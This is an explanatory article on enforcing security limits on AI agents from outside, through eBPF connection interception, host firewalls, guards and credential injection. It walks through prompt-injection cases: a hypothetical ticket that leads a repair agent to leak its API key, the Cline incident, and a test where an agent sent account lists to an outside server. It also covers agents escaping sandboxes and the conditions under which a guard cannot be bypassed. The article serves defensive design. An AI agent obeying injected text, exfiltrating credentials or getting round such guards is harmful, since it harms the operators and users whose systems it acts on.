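# Security boundaries for AI agents enforced by infrastructure, through network interception, mutual TLS and attested short-lived tokens

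## Why should an agent's code not hold its own authority?

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it run code, call tools and act over many steps. To do useful work it needs authority, which is everything a program can do to other systems through its permissions and the credentials it can use. An infrastructure-enforced security boundary limits that authority from outside the agent. The operating system, the network and the hardware keep the credentials and apply the limits, and the agent's own program does neither. The underlying ideas date from the operating-system security of the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2026 a series of system designs applied them to agents. One of these, *Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from engineers at the games company Roblox, sends all of an agent's traffic through a guard, a trusted program that the agent cannot reach or alter.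 Their starting complaint is that developers write identity checks and permission logic into the agent's own code, repeat them from one program to the next, and piece together credentials as they go.

### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The agent's program assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text. If the text names a tool and its arguments, the program runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt for the next round. Everything a tool returns, such as a web page, therefore ends up in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions.

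The model only produces text. Effects on the world come from the program and the other processes it starts, and these depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, memory and network devices. A process makes a system call to have the kernel open a file, start a program or connect to an address. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security framework for agents, uses system calls as its control point because even a highly autonomous agent needs them to access a file or open a connection. The kernel checks each call against the permissions of the process's user account. Root is the administrator account, which can change the system's protections. A process normally passes its account on to whatever it starts, so a script that an agent downloads and runs has the agent's permissions.

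Operators usually run an agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is either a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own view of files, processes and network but shares the host machine's kernel, and one flaw in that kernel can be enough to let the code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Products such as gVisor fall between the two, placing a second, smaller kernel between the program and the real one. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in ten years for Docker, the standard container system, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity, and one for the gVisor type. Docker's far wider use may account for part of that gap.

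A sandbox protects the machine it runs on. Remote services need a different protection because they authorize requests by checking a credential, such as a password, an API key or a token. Most are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) observes that the authorization standards now in use for agents issue bearer tokens by default and do not specify where the client should keep its keys. If a key is kept inside the sandbox, the sandbox does not protect the service that accepts it.

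Credentials travel over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The server first sends a certificate, in which an authority the client trusts confirms that a public key belongs to a certain name, and proves that it has the matching private key. The two ends then agree on fresh keys for the connection, so nobody between them can read the data or alter it unnoticed. Ordinary TLS identifies only the server, and the client usually sends its API key afterwards through the encrypted channel. In mutual TLS, both ends present certificates. The platform in *Agyn* (2026) gives each agent its own certificate at start-up, so the TLS handshake identifies the caller before any application code runs. The handshake does not limit what the caller can then request. *KedgeFlow* (2026) points out that an authenticated agent can still be malicious, since a certificate identifies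 a process but gives no evidence of its intentions.

### The repair agent

A software company might run two agents on separate machines. The repair agent reads a ticket from the company's public bug tracker, finds the fault, writes a fix and pushes it (uploads the changed files) to a code host, an outside service that stores the company's repositories. It then asks the test agent to run the tests, and reads the result. The code host accepts an API key, a secret string sent with each request. The simplest setup stores this key in the repair agent's settings file or environment variables, and the key permits writes to every repository the company owns.

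Anyone can file a ticket, so an attacker can file one that describes a plausible crash and includes, in what looks like a pasted error log, an instruction to run a certain diagnostic script before attempting the repair. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. If the model follows the instruction, the program runs the script under the agent's own account, and the script reads the key and sends it to the attacker's server. The attacker can then push to any repository from their own machine. Shutting down the agent does not stop this, because the key works until somebody revokes it.

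The script could also use the key without stealing it, to put a back door into the payment code or change the pipeline that builds the company's releases. Or it could give the test agent a "test suite" that attacks the other machine. Moving the key out of the agent's process prevents the theft but does not by itself prevent the misuse, because an agent allowed to request a push can still request a harmful one.

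An attacker does not have to deceive the model. Repairing software involves installing other people's packages, and a compromised package can carry a malicious install script. *Agent Authenticator* lists such a script as a separate adversary. It runs on the same host and with the same user privileges as the agent, so it can read whatever the agent's process can read.

Something close to this example happened to Cline, a coding tool. In December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent to sort the issues that users filed on GitHub. The agent started whenever any user opened an issue, its prompt included the issue's title, and it could run shell commands and read and write files (Willison, 2026). *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that a crafted title could steer the agent into planting files in a cache that other automated jobs reused, including the jobs that published Cline's nightly releases.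 Through those jobs, an attacker could steal the publishing credentials. Anyone with a GitHub account could do this until 9 February 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown actor reportedly did so, and on 17 February used a still-valid token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line package, which installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and revoked the token the same day.

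The publishing keys belonged to other jobs, but the sorting agent could get them through its authority over a shared cache. Listing the secrets in the agent's process would not have revealed this risk, which is a reason to define a program's authority by what it can cause as well as what it holds. Attackers can also steal credentials more directly. SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 that researchers had hijacked coding agents from three vendors with crafted titles and comments on GitHub. In one case, the agent extracted credentials and printed them as a security finding.

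### The confused deputy

The pattern is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there was stored in a system directory called SYSX, and the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned that the company's billing records were in SYSX, in a file called BILL, and gave that name. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

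Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused all file names in other directories, it would break a useful feature. If it refused names in SYSX, it would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and BILL was not the only sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong when someone granted the compiler an extra permission for a different purpose. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence it held, and could not specify which of the two to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program like this, which uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

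Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon met applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler holds another for the statistics file. A user who has no capability for BILL cannot pass one to the compiler. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that access-control and capability systems are fundamentally different, and define what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

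The repair agent is in the compiler's position, with a key from the company and directions that come partly from whoever wrote the ticket. The agent's problem is worse, though. Hardy's compiler had separate lines of code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a language model has no such separation. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, has a complete cure because the database engine can treat commands and data differently. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit the damage and not to count on a cure.

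He passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would reduce the repair agent to a stranger's privileges as soon as it opened a ticket, and a stranger may not push code. The company wants the fix, so it has to let text from outsiders influence at least some privileged action. It must then decide which action to allow and where to put the rule that confines it.

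### Model, program and infrastructure

Suppose the repair agent may push only to a new branch (a separate line of changes that a person merges later) in the repository its ticket concerns. The company can put this rule in the model's training or prompt, write it into the agent's code, or have the surrounding infrastructure enforce it.

A rule enforced by the model can draw on the most information, because the model has the ticket, the source code and the task together in its context. It can recognise that a bug in the search page gives no reason to edit the payment code, and it can refuse a push that the letter of the rule allows, such as a patch to the right repository that quietly removes a password check. A fixed rule could not anticipate every case of that kind. Training and prompting also take no features away from the user, but they cannot guarantee that the model will follow the rule.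 Pirch and colleagues note that security guidance in an agent's instruction files takes effect only through the model, so later text can override it. Methods that mark outside text as data, or train the model to give priority to the operator's instructions, lower the odds of a successful injection, and David C recommends some of them on that understanding. But low odds are a poor defence against an attacker who can try again. If an injection worked once in a hundred independent attempts, an attacker who filed a hundred tickets would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63 percent, of succeeding at least once.

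A check in the agent's program returns the same result every time. For example, the program's push tool can compare the branch and repository with the task and refuse any push that doesn't match. The check can also use the program's record of which ticket started the job, who approved it and what the agent has done so far. This catches many errors by an agent that makes mistakes but does not look for ways around the check. However, the check covers only the calls that go through it. Wu and colleagues describe enforcement in a library or language runtime as easy to bypass, because an agent can start new processes and open its own network connections. The repair agent needs a shell to repair software, and from the shell it can contact the code host directly with the key. It may also be able to edit the file that contains the check. In all four of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues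 examined, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that handles untrusted input. Checks that inspect text can also miss variations in how code is written. OpenClaw's security audit looked for one dangerous function call but recognised it only when its parentheses were on the same line, so it missed every other valid way of writing the call.

Infrastructure can make the rule hold whatever the agent's program does. The kernel can refuse connections to anywhere but the guard, for example with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. The guard can hold the key and add it only to requests that satisfy the rule. This guarantee holds only if the enforcing parts work and no other route exists. *KedgeFlow* lists several possible routes: direct programming interfaces, credentials in a shell, remote sessions, subagents, administrators'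 tools, and tokens that a process has inherited from an earlier one.

A guard outside the agent's code has less information about what an action is for. At the level of system calls, it can observe only reads and writes, and even these need interpretation. Lu and colleagues had to build a table that maps Linux's many calls to a handful of permissions. The single call `sendfile`, for example, copies a file straight to another file or to a network connection, so it needs permission to read at one end and to write at the other. A guard that reads whole requests can do better where the request has a clear structure. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives an example from Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their containers. Its ordinary permissions can control whether an agent may change the number of running copies of a service, but they cannot allow the change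 and still forbid setting the number to zero. A further rule at the central server can do this by inspecting the content of each request, and it applies even if an agent calls the server directly with a stolen token. No such rule can determine whether a patch repairs the search page or sabotages it. *Airlock* (2026), one of the stricter designs, explicitly excludes both the correctness of an agent's output and the misuse of authorized services from its guarantees.

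A sound design uses all three places. The infrastructure should limit the worst outcome, while the model and the program, which have the relevant information, should choose among the many actions permitted within that limit. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar division for coding agents: explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority, so being assigned to fix a failing test should not give it write access to the release pipeline. The paper also cautions that nobody has yet tested such separation designs in software repositories, where legitimate documentation is full of commands that readers are supposed to run. This caution applies directly to the repair agent.

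### The reference monitor

The requirements for a mechanism that has to hold against its own users go back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reports an expert panel's conclusions for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, defence had meant keeping outsiders away from the machine, but the panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. The only defence against such a user is to control how programs execute. The panel called its concept for this control the reference monitor, in which the system checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what it has authorized. A working implementation has to meet three requirements.

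- The system must always invoke it. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards themselves. Later writers call this complete mediation; Wu and colleagues call the network version no-bypass.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that a user can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

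Anderson uses a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, to show what the demands rule out. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always apply. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not meet the demands either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

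The repair agent's rule fails the first two requirements of the same test if it is kept in the agent's program, because the shell offers a way round it and the agent's account may be able to change it. A language model falls far short of the third, because it has billions of learned parameters and no one can examine its behaviour on every input. A guard outside the sandbox can meet all three requirements, but it still has to be kept small, and a guard that must interpret many complicated protocols grows towards the size that Anderson's panel objected to. The monitor is also not enough by itself, because the panel assumed that the system identifies its users reliably and that the communication lines have their own protection. Agents on different machines need separate machinery for both.

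### Assuming a hostile agent

Designers of agent infrastructure presume that the agent is malicious, much as Anderson's panel presumed a malicious user. Lu and colleagues state this as two assumptions. Their Assumption of Capabilities is that agents can carry out sophisticated attacks against any security mechanism. An agent that can do complicated technical work can use the same skill to escape its confinement, and a web page might give it the details of an unpublished flaw in its container software. Their Assumption of Maliciousness is that agents "will eventually be lured to become malicious", since no theory guarantees how a model behaves and agents constantly take in unchecked material from the internet. They conclude that no important credential should enter the agent's context, so the agent may refer to a credential but not read it.

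Taken literally, the capability assumption implies that an agent could defeat any mechanism, including ClawLess. Lu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that their trusted components, including gVisor, have no vulnerabilities. They concede that no such software exists, and try to approximate it by keeping the trusted code small. *Airlock* instead assumes that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its virtual machine, so it puts enforcement in a different virtual machine. *Agent Authenticator* excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's computer. "Fully hostile" therefore always means hostile within some stated limits, and two systems that both claim to withstand a hostile agent may be claiming quite different things.

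The word "eventually" is also stronger than the argument supports. Agents' constant exposure to hostile text shows only that any of them may become harmful, which is enough for design purposes. Most agents behave well most of the time, but designers still adopt the assumption because it means they don't have to find out why an agent does harm. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted whether a bad call comes from an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of its task, and *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) likewise models an agent that may be compromised, misaligned or merely faulty. A push that deletes the payment code does the same damage in each case. A boundary that withstands a deliberate attacker also stops an accident, as long as both need the same forbidden action.

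An agent's record of good behaviour covers only the inputs it has met so far, and an attacker looks for the ones it has not. Anderson makes a similar point about the "tiger teams" that tested computers by trying to break into them. When a team failed, the system's security was still unknown. An agent's record also goes out of date quickly, because operators replace the model, add tools and rewrite prompts. A security argument that does not rely on the model's good behaviour does not have to be made again after each of these changes.

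The assumption has drawbacks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that tight privileges make an agent less useful. Their guarantees exclude denial of service because a hostile agent can always do no work. The company's repair agent has to push patches to be useful, so a hostile one can push a bad patch to its one permitted branch. The company can ensure in advance that the agent can push nothing worse, and have a person read the branch before merging.

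## How can the system force every connection through a guard?

A guard can apply its rules only to traffic that reaches it. Operators often route traffic through a proxy by setting an environment variable, but the repair agent runs compilers, package managers and other people's install scripts, which may ignore that variable. Anderson's panel wanted a check that the system always invokes. For network traffic, an operator can put that check in the kernel, which handles every connection a process opens, or outside the machine that runs the agent's code.

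### Loading a program into the kernel

Linux operators usually use eBPF, added in version 3.18 in December 2014, to run checks inside the kernel. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes it as a safe, programmable virtual machine inside the kernel. With eBPF, an operator can add a rule without rebuilding the kernel or installing a kernel module, in which a single fault can crash the whole system.

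*eBPF Documentation*, the introduction on the project's website, describes the steps. A programmer usually writes the rule in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, instructions for a simple imaginary processor. A privileged process loads the bytecode into the kernel with the `bpf` system call. The kernel's verifier checks the bytecode, and if it passes, the kernel translates it into the real processor's instructions. The process then attaches the program to a hook, a fixed point in the kernel's code such as the start of a system call or the arrival of a packet. The kernel then runs the program each time it reaches that point. The program can call only a fixed set of kernel functions, called helpers. It stores data in maps, tables that other eBPF programs and suitably privileged ordinary programs can also use.

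According to *eBPF verifier*, part of the kernel's documentation, the verifier first checks a program's structure, then simulates the possible paths from the first instruction and tracks what each register could contain. It records the range of possible values for a number and the kind of memory a pointer points to. For example, a program that reads a packet's 14-byte Ethernet header must first compare the position 14 bytes in with the end of the packet. On the path where the packet is long enough, the verifier marks those 14 bytes as safe to read. It rejects a program that skips the comparison. Early versions also rejected every loop, but the current verifier accepts a loop if it can establish that the loop ends.

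*eBPF Documentation* calls the verifier a safety tool, not a security tool. The verifier doesn't check what a program is for, so a program that lets all traffic through can pass as easily as one that blocks it. The operator has to review the policy separately.

The kernel also restricts which processes can load eBPF programs. By default, a process must be root or have a Linux capability called CAP_BPF. Linux capabilities are named portions of root's power and are largely unrelated to the capabilities Hardy preferred. Network programs also require CAP_NET_ADMIN, according to eBPF Docs, a technical reference. An agent without these privileges cannot load its own network program to compete with the operator's.

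### Hooks for sockets, connections and packets

The kernel must identify which processes belong to the sandbox. Linux tracks them with control groups, which are sets of processes that it manages together. A new process starts in its parent's group, so a script that the agent runs, and anything that script starts, stays in the sandbox's group. When an operator attaches an eBPF program to a group, the kernel runs that program for every process in the group, whatever language the process was written in.

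A process communicates through a socket, the kernel object for one end of a connection. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK* describes hooks that run when a process in the group creates, releases or binds a socket (binding gives it a local address). The attached program can read the socket's type, protocol and address family, such as IPv4 or IPv6, and can refuse the operation. An operator can use this to refuse every kind of socket the other rules don't handle.

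The system can next intervene when the process names a destination. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* describes hooks that run on the `connect` system call, where a program can refuse the call or overwrite its address. IPv4 and IPv6 have separate hooks. Datagrams, the single messages of UDP, also have their own hooks because a process can send them without connecting first. According to *bpf*, a kernel patch proposal (Fomichev, 2021), the hook for sending datagrams covers unconnected UDP, while connected UDP goes through the connect hook. A rule for ordinary internet traffic therefore needs programs at four hooks, two for each version of IP.

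The kernel also offers hooks for individual packets, lower in the network stack. One kind, described in eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SKB*, also attaches to a control group and can drop packets but not change them. Another kind works on the virtual network interface, which is usually one end of a virtual cable between the container and the host. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_SCHED_CLS* describes a version of this cable called netkit, available since kernel 6.7, that lets the host attach a program to the container's outgoing path. The kernel allows changes to that program only through the host's end, so code in the container cannot remove it. The host can also create the cable with a "blackhole" default, which drops every packet unless a program on the host explicitly lets it through.

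The connect hook can redirect a connection before it starts and has access to the identity of the calling process, but it runs only for the calls it covers. The packet hook has less information about where a packet came from, but every packet that leaves by the interface must pass through it. A careful design uses the connect hook to steer traffic to the guard and the packet hook to drop anything going elsewhere, so a gap in the steering causes a failed connection rather than an unguarded one.

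### The repair agent's connection

Suppose the repair agent runs `git push`. Git looks up the code host's name, receives the address 192.0.2.10, creates a socket, and calls `connect` with that address and port 443. iximiuz Labs' *Transparent Egress Proxy with eBPF and Envoy* shows with working code how the kernel can send such a connection to a proxy without changing the program that opened it. The following steps use a guard in place of the proxy.

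1. Before any packet leaves, the kernel runs the program on the connect hook. The program can read the identifier of the caller's control group, which tells it that the call came from the repair agent's sandbox.
2. The program saves 192.0.2.10 and port 443 in a map. It files them under the socket's cookie, a number that the kernel uses to identify that socket.
3. It overwrites the destination with the guard's address and port, and lets the call continue. The kernel connects Git to the guard.
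4. Once the connection exists, another eBPF program records which source port belongs to that cookie. The connect hook could not have done this because, as Fomichev points out, it normally runs before the kernel has chosen a source port.
5. The guard accepts the connection and asks the kernel where it was originally going, using a standard request designed for firewall redirection. A third eBPF program intercepts the request, goes from the source port to the cookie and from the cookie to the saved destination, and supplies 192.0.2.10 and port 443 as the answer.
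6. The guard checks this destination against its policy. If the policy allows it, the guard opens a connection of its own to the code host.

Git needs no special settings. An example in eBPF Docs also hooks the system call that a program uses to look up the address at the other end of its connection, so that the call returns the original address.

If the guard were in the same control group as the agent, the connect hook would send the guard's own connection in the last step back to the guard, in an endless loop. iximiuz Labs avoids this by having the proxy mark its own sockets and the hook skip marked ones, and mentions that the proxy could run outside the group instead. Either works for a demonstration. If the agent is hostile, the guard should run outside the group, so that its exemption depends on where it runs and not on a mark that processes put on their own sockets.

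The demonstration also redirects connections to the machine's own internal address, because the client and proxy share one machine. In Grimlock, the guard on each host runs in its own confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects from the host. Connections therefore have to cross from one virtual machine to another, and the guard needs its own record of where each connection came from. Wu and colleagues say the record contains the sandbox's identity, the source and destination addresses, the destination port, a hash of the requested permissions and an expiry time. They do not specify which eBPF hooks they use, and they report no measurements, so the interception's performance is still unknown.

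### Watching traffic and controlling it

Some eBPF systems for agents only observe. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to connect what an agent intends with what its processes do. It places probes on the functions in encryption libraries, such as OpenSSL, that programs call to send and receive protected data. The text is still readable at that point, so AgentSight can record the agent's prompts and the model's replies. Other probes record kernel events, such as a process starting a program, opening a file or making a connection.

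A separate program links the two records. It tracks the agent's process tree, looks for actions in the 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and matches file names, addresses and commands in the reply with those in later system calls. Another language model then assesses whether the actions in the combined record fit the task. In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified an attack with high confidence.

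By then, however, the file had been sent, since the transfer was part of the record that revealed the attack. AgentSight has far more context than a connect hook and can help an operator work out what happened, but it doesn't stop the connection. With a connect hook, the kernel waits for the program's result and abandons the call if the program rejects it. Some tools both monitor and intervene. Tetragon, which Narasimha uses as a last layer of defence, watches system calls but can also kill a process, for instance one that opens a token file in a sandbox that shouldn't contain one.

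Observing the agent with AgentSight slowed it by only 2.9 percent on average over three programming tasks, from 0.4 percent for compiling a repository to 4.9 percent for writing code. The figures for single tasks are rough because an agent's running time varies and Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without.

### A firewall outside a small virtual machine

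Before eBPF became common, operators redirected traffic with the kernel's firewall, and many still do. iximiuz Labs describes how Istio, a system that puts a proxy beside each service in a Kubernetes cluster, does this. When an application sends a packet, a firewall rule changes its destination port to 15001, where the proxy listens. The proxy finds the original destination and opens a new connection, and another rule lets the proxy's own traffic leave. Istio puts these rules inside the pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers with a shared network. This placement works well if the application is cooperative.

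If an agent might be hostile, the operator can run it in a small virtual machine and keep the firewall on the host. Everything the virtual machine sends through its simulated network card comes out at an interface on the host. A firewall rule there can send this traffic to the guard and drop whatever the guard does not handle. Administrator rights inside the virtual machine do not extend to the host's firewall. *Airlock* relies on a similar separation.

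In this arrangement, the agent's code and the firewall do not share a kernel. The operator still has to trust the guard, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the host's kernel, which processes the packets. Unlike a connect hook, the host can identify only the virtual machine that sent a packet, not the process inside it. That is usually enough if each virtual machine contains one agent, because the whole machine then has a single set of permissions.

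### A second kernel between the agent and the host

ClawLess, by Lu and colleagues, runs the agent on a user-space kernel, the same type of sandbox as gVisor, and adds eBPF programs that run at the start of every system call. A short program reads the call's number and jumps to the handler for that call. The handler for `read`, for example, finds out which file the call refers to and checks the request against the policy. An operator can replace one handler without stopping the system or changing the others.

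Because the handlers cover files as well as sockets, a policy can restrict network access based on which files the agent has read. Lu and colleagues give a rule that lets an agent use the network freely until it reads a sensitive file and then forbids all outgoing writes. In their notation, the rule is roughly Read(*f*) ⇒ □ ¬Write(*s*), where *f* is the file, *s* is an outgoing socket and □ means "at all later times". A guard that receives only network traffic cannot apply this rule because it has no record of what the agent has read. The rule is too strict for some files. The repair agent has to read the company's source code and then push a change to it, so the company could not classify the code as sensitive without stopping the work.

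Lu and colleagues describe the policies as formally verified. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions among logical statements, checks a configuration against general principles. One such principle is that a downloaded script must never have more permissions than the agent that runs it. This can catch a badly written policy before anyone uses it, but it does not verify the handlers or gVisor. The sample handler ends with a check, but the paper does not explain how a failed check stops the call. A program at this type of hook normally observes an event and cannot cancel it, so another component has to refuse the call. Lu and colleagues have not published an evaluation.

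A comparison of the main ways to isolate an agent rates each for compatibility with existing programs, ease of interaction with the host, ease of deployment, and security.

| Type | Example | Kernel that serves the agent's code | Compatibility | Interaction | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard container | Docker | The host's | High | High | High | Low |
| User-space kernel | gVisor | A second kernel that runs on the host's | High | High | High | High |
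| Virtual machine | Kata Containers | Its own | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Confidential container | CoCo | Its own, in hardware-protected memory | Low | Low | Low | Highest |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they favour the type that ClawLess uses. Lu and colleagues rate virtual machines low for deployment because they consider the high privileges these require infeasible in the cloud. Narasimha's survey of managed Kubernetes services suggests that virtual machines can be deployed there, since Microsoft's service offers pods in Kata virtual machines as a managed feature. Google's offers gVisor, while Amazon's had no managed option, so operators had to install either one themselves. Narasimha also notes that gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, which the ratings don't take into account.

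The components an operator has to trust are less clear than the table implies. Lu and colleagues class the host's kernel as something to protect that might itself have flaws, yet their eBPF checks run inside it. A user-space kernel greatly reduces the agent's contact with the host's kernel, but both kernels remain part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold.

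### Egress rules by host name

Kubernetes operators often start with a list of the places an agent may contact. In Narasimha's design, the agent's pods cannot send or receive any traffic by default. The operator then allows DNS lookups and connections to two places: the gateway that guards tool calls, and one outside host, which serves the language model. The pods cannot reach the server that controls the cluster, so the agent can change the cluster only through tools behind the gateway. The sandboxes that run generated code normally get no outside access.

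Standard Kubernetes rules identify outside destinations by IP address, but large services change their addresses often, so Narasimha uses rules that contain host names. Packets don't carry host names, so the network software typically watches the answers to name lookups and permits the addresses returned for allowed names. Cilium, the open-source network layer in his main example, builds on the same kernel facilities as the redirection described above. Cilium's *eBPF Program Types* lists the program type that runs on connect hooks alongside two that handle packets.

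The cloud providers' versions have different limits. Google's accepts at most 50 addresses for each name. Microsoft's is a paid add-on and may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second for each pod. Amazon's own network plug-in does not support host names, so an operator on Amazon needs Cilium or a proxy that all traffic must use.

According to Narasimha, this approach has to trust the Kubernetes control plane, the container runtime and the kernel of each node (a machine in the cluster). With ordinary containers, the agent shares the node's kernel, which also enforces the rules, so one serious kernel flaw could defeat both the isolation and the egress policy. Running the pod under gVisor or Kata puts another kernel between the agent and the node's kernel. The approach also has to trust anyone who can edit the cluster's policies or the labels on pods, since Narasimha's rule uses those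 labels to identify agents.

A host-name rule is simple to write and blocks most destinations, but it doesn't limit what the agent sends to the destinations that remain. Narasimha acknowledges that the rule has to allow the model's host, and that anything in the agent's context goes there by design. For the repair agent, a rule that allows the code host also allows every repository on it.

### Conditions for no-bypass

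Preventing connections from bypassing the guard depends on several conditions, and an operator should be able to test each of them. Installing eBPF, a firewall or an egress policy is not enough by itself.

- The rules must cover every protocol and address family that the sandbox can use, and block the rest. The iximiuz Labs program handles only IPv4, which is fine for a lesson and would be a hole in a security boundary. A default that drops everything is safer than a list of things to block, because it also covers whatever the list's author forgot.
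- Name lookups need the same control as other traffic, since a lookup is itself a message to the outside. The sandbox should be able to reach only a resolver that the operator runs, and that resolver should answer only for permitted names. Narasimha's sample policy allows lookups of any name, which is looser than its rule for connections.
- Local sockets need separate attention. Two processes on one machine can communicate without using a network interface, so packet hooks there have nothing to examine. The sandbox should contain no socket, shared directory or device that leads to a more privileged service, apart from the guard's own entrance.
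- Incoming connections have to go through the guard as well. Grimlock intercepts both directions, and Narasimha blocks incoming traffic by default.
- The hooks must be in place before the agent's first process starts, and that process must not inherit a connection that somebody opened earlier.
- The agent must have no right to alter the hooks. This rules out CAP_BPF, CAP_NET_ADMIN and root on the kernel where the hooks run. The agent also must not be able to leave its control group or write to the maps. The kernel itself protects the code of a loaded program and crashes if something modifies it, but any process with the right permissions can change the data in a map. If the map contains the list of permitted destinations, changing the data changes the policy.
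- If the guard or a hook fails, traffic must stop. Netkit's blackhole default does this for a missing program, and netkit also drops a packet if a program returns a value that it does not recognise.

Real designs combine several mechanisms because the conditions apply to the whole path. The conditions also assume that the kernel enforcing the rules works correctly. If the agent's code runs on that kernel, a kernel flaw can invalidate all of them at once, which is the main argument for moving enforcement to the host of a virtual machine.

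### Encrypted requests

Suppose the repair agent fetches the source code of the search page and then pushes a change to the payment code. Git makes both requests to the same address and port. The connect hook runs before Git has sent anything, so it has no request to examine. The packet hooks run after Git's TLS library has encrypted the data inside Git's own process, so the kernel receives only encrypted bytes and the addresses and ports it needs to deliver them. An eBPF program can therefore tell which sandbox is communicating, with which machine, and how much it sends, but not which repository is involved or whether the request is a fetch or a push.

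AgentSight can read the text because its probes are inside the process, at the functions where encryption starts. Even if the kernel had the readable text, eBPF would be a poor place to interpret it, because the verifier limits a program's size and complexity, and the rules for a code host require software that understands the host's protocol. The hook should instead pass the connection to the guard, with a trustworthy record of who opened it. To apply a rule such as "push only to this branch", the guard has to be one end of the encrypted connection.

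## How can an agent use a service without holding its key?

Most outside services, like the company's code host, accept an ordinary API key and cannot check what software the sender is running. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares the usual ways to give an agent access to them. An API key inside the sandbox is the simplest and least secure. An identity token that the agent exchanges for a short-lived access token is safer, but many services don't support the exchange. The third way, credential injection, uses a proxy outside the sandbox to add the key to requests after they leave. A guard that already receives all of the agent's traffic is well placed to do this.

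Giving the agent the key is still common. For example, E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, offers a Git helper function called `dangerouslyAuthenticate` that stores the user's token on the sandbox's disk, where any process can read it.

### The repair agent's push

Git uses two requests to push over HTTPS. A GET retrieves the repository's current list of branches, and a POST then uploads the changes. The guard handles each as follows.

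1. Git prepares the request without a key, or with a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands in for the key.
2. The kernel redirects Git's connection to the guard. Git begins a TLS handshake, and its first message names the host it wants to reach.
3. The guard creates a certificate for that name and signs it with its own certificate authority. Git accepts the certificate because the operator has installed this authority in the sandbox's list of trusted ones. Git's encrypted connection therefore ends at the guard, which makes the guard a TLS-terminating proxy.
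4. The guard decrypts the request and compares its host, method and path with the policy. It refuses a request that no rule allows.
5. The guard removes any credential that came from the sandbox and inserts the real key.
6. The guard opens its own TLS connection to the code host, checks the host's certificate, and sends the request. The response comes back through the guard.

The guard has to check the code host's certificate because Git no longer can. Without this check, a script could connect to the attacker's server while giving the code host's name. If the guard chose the key by that name but kept the address the script had connected to, it would send the key to the attacker. Alibaba Cloud's *Outbound request header transformation* describes the same check in its sandboxes.

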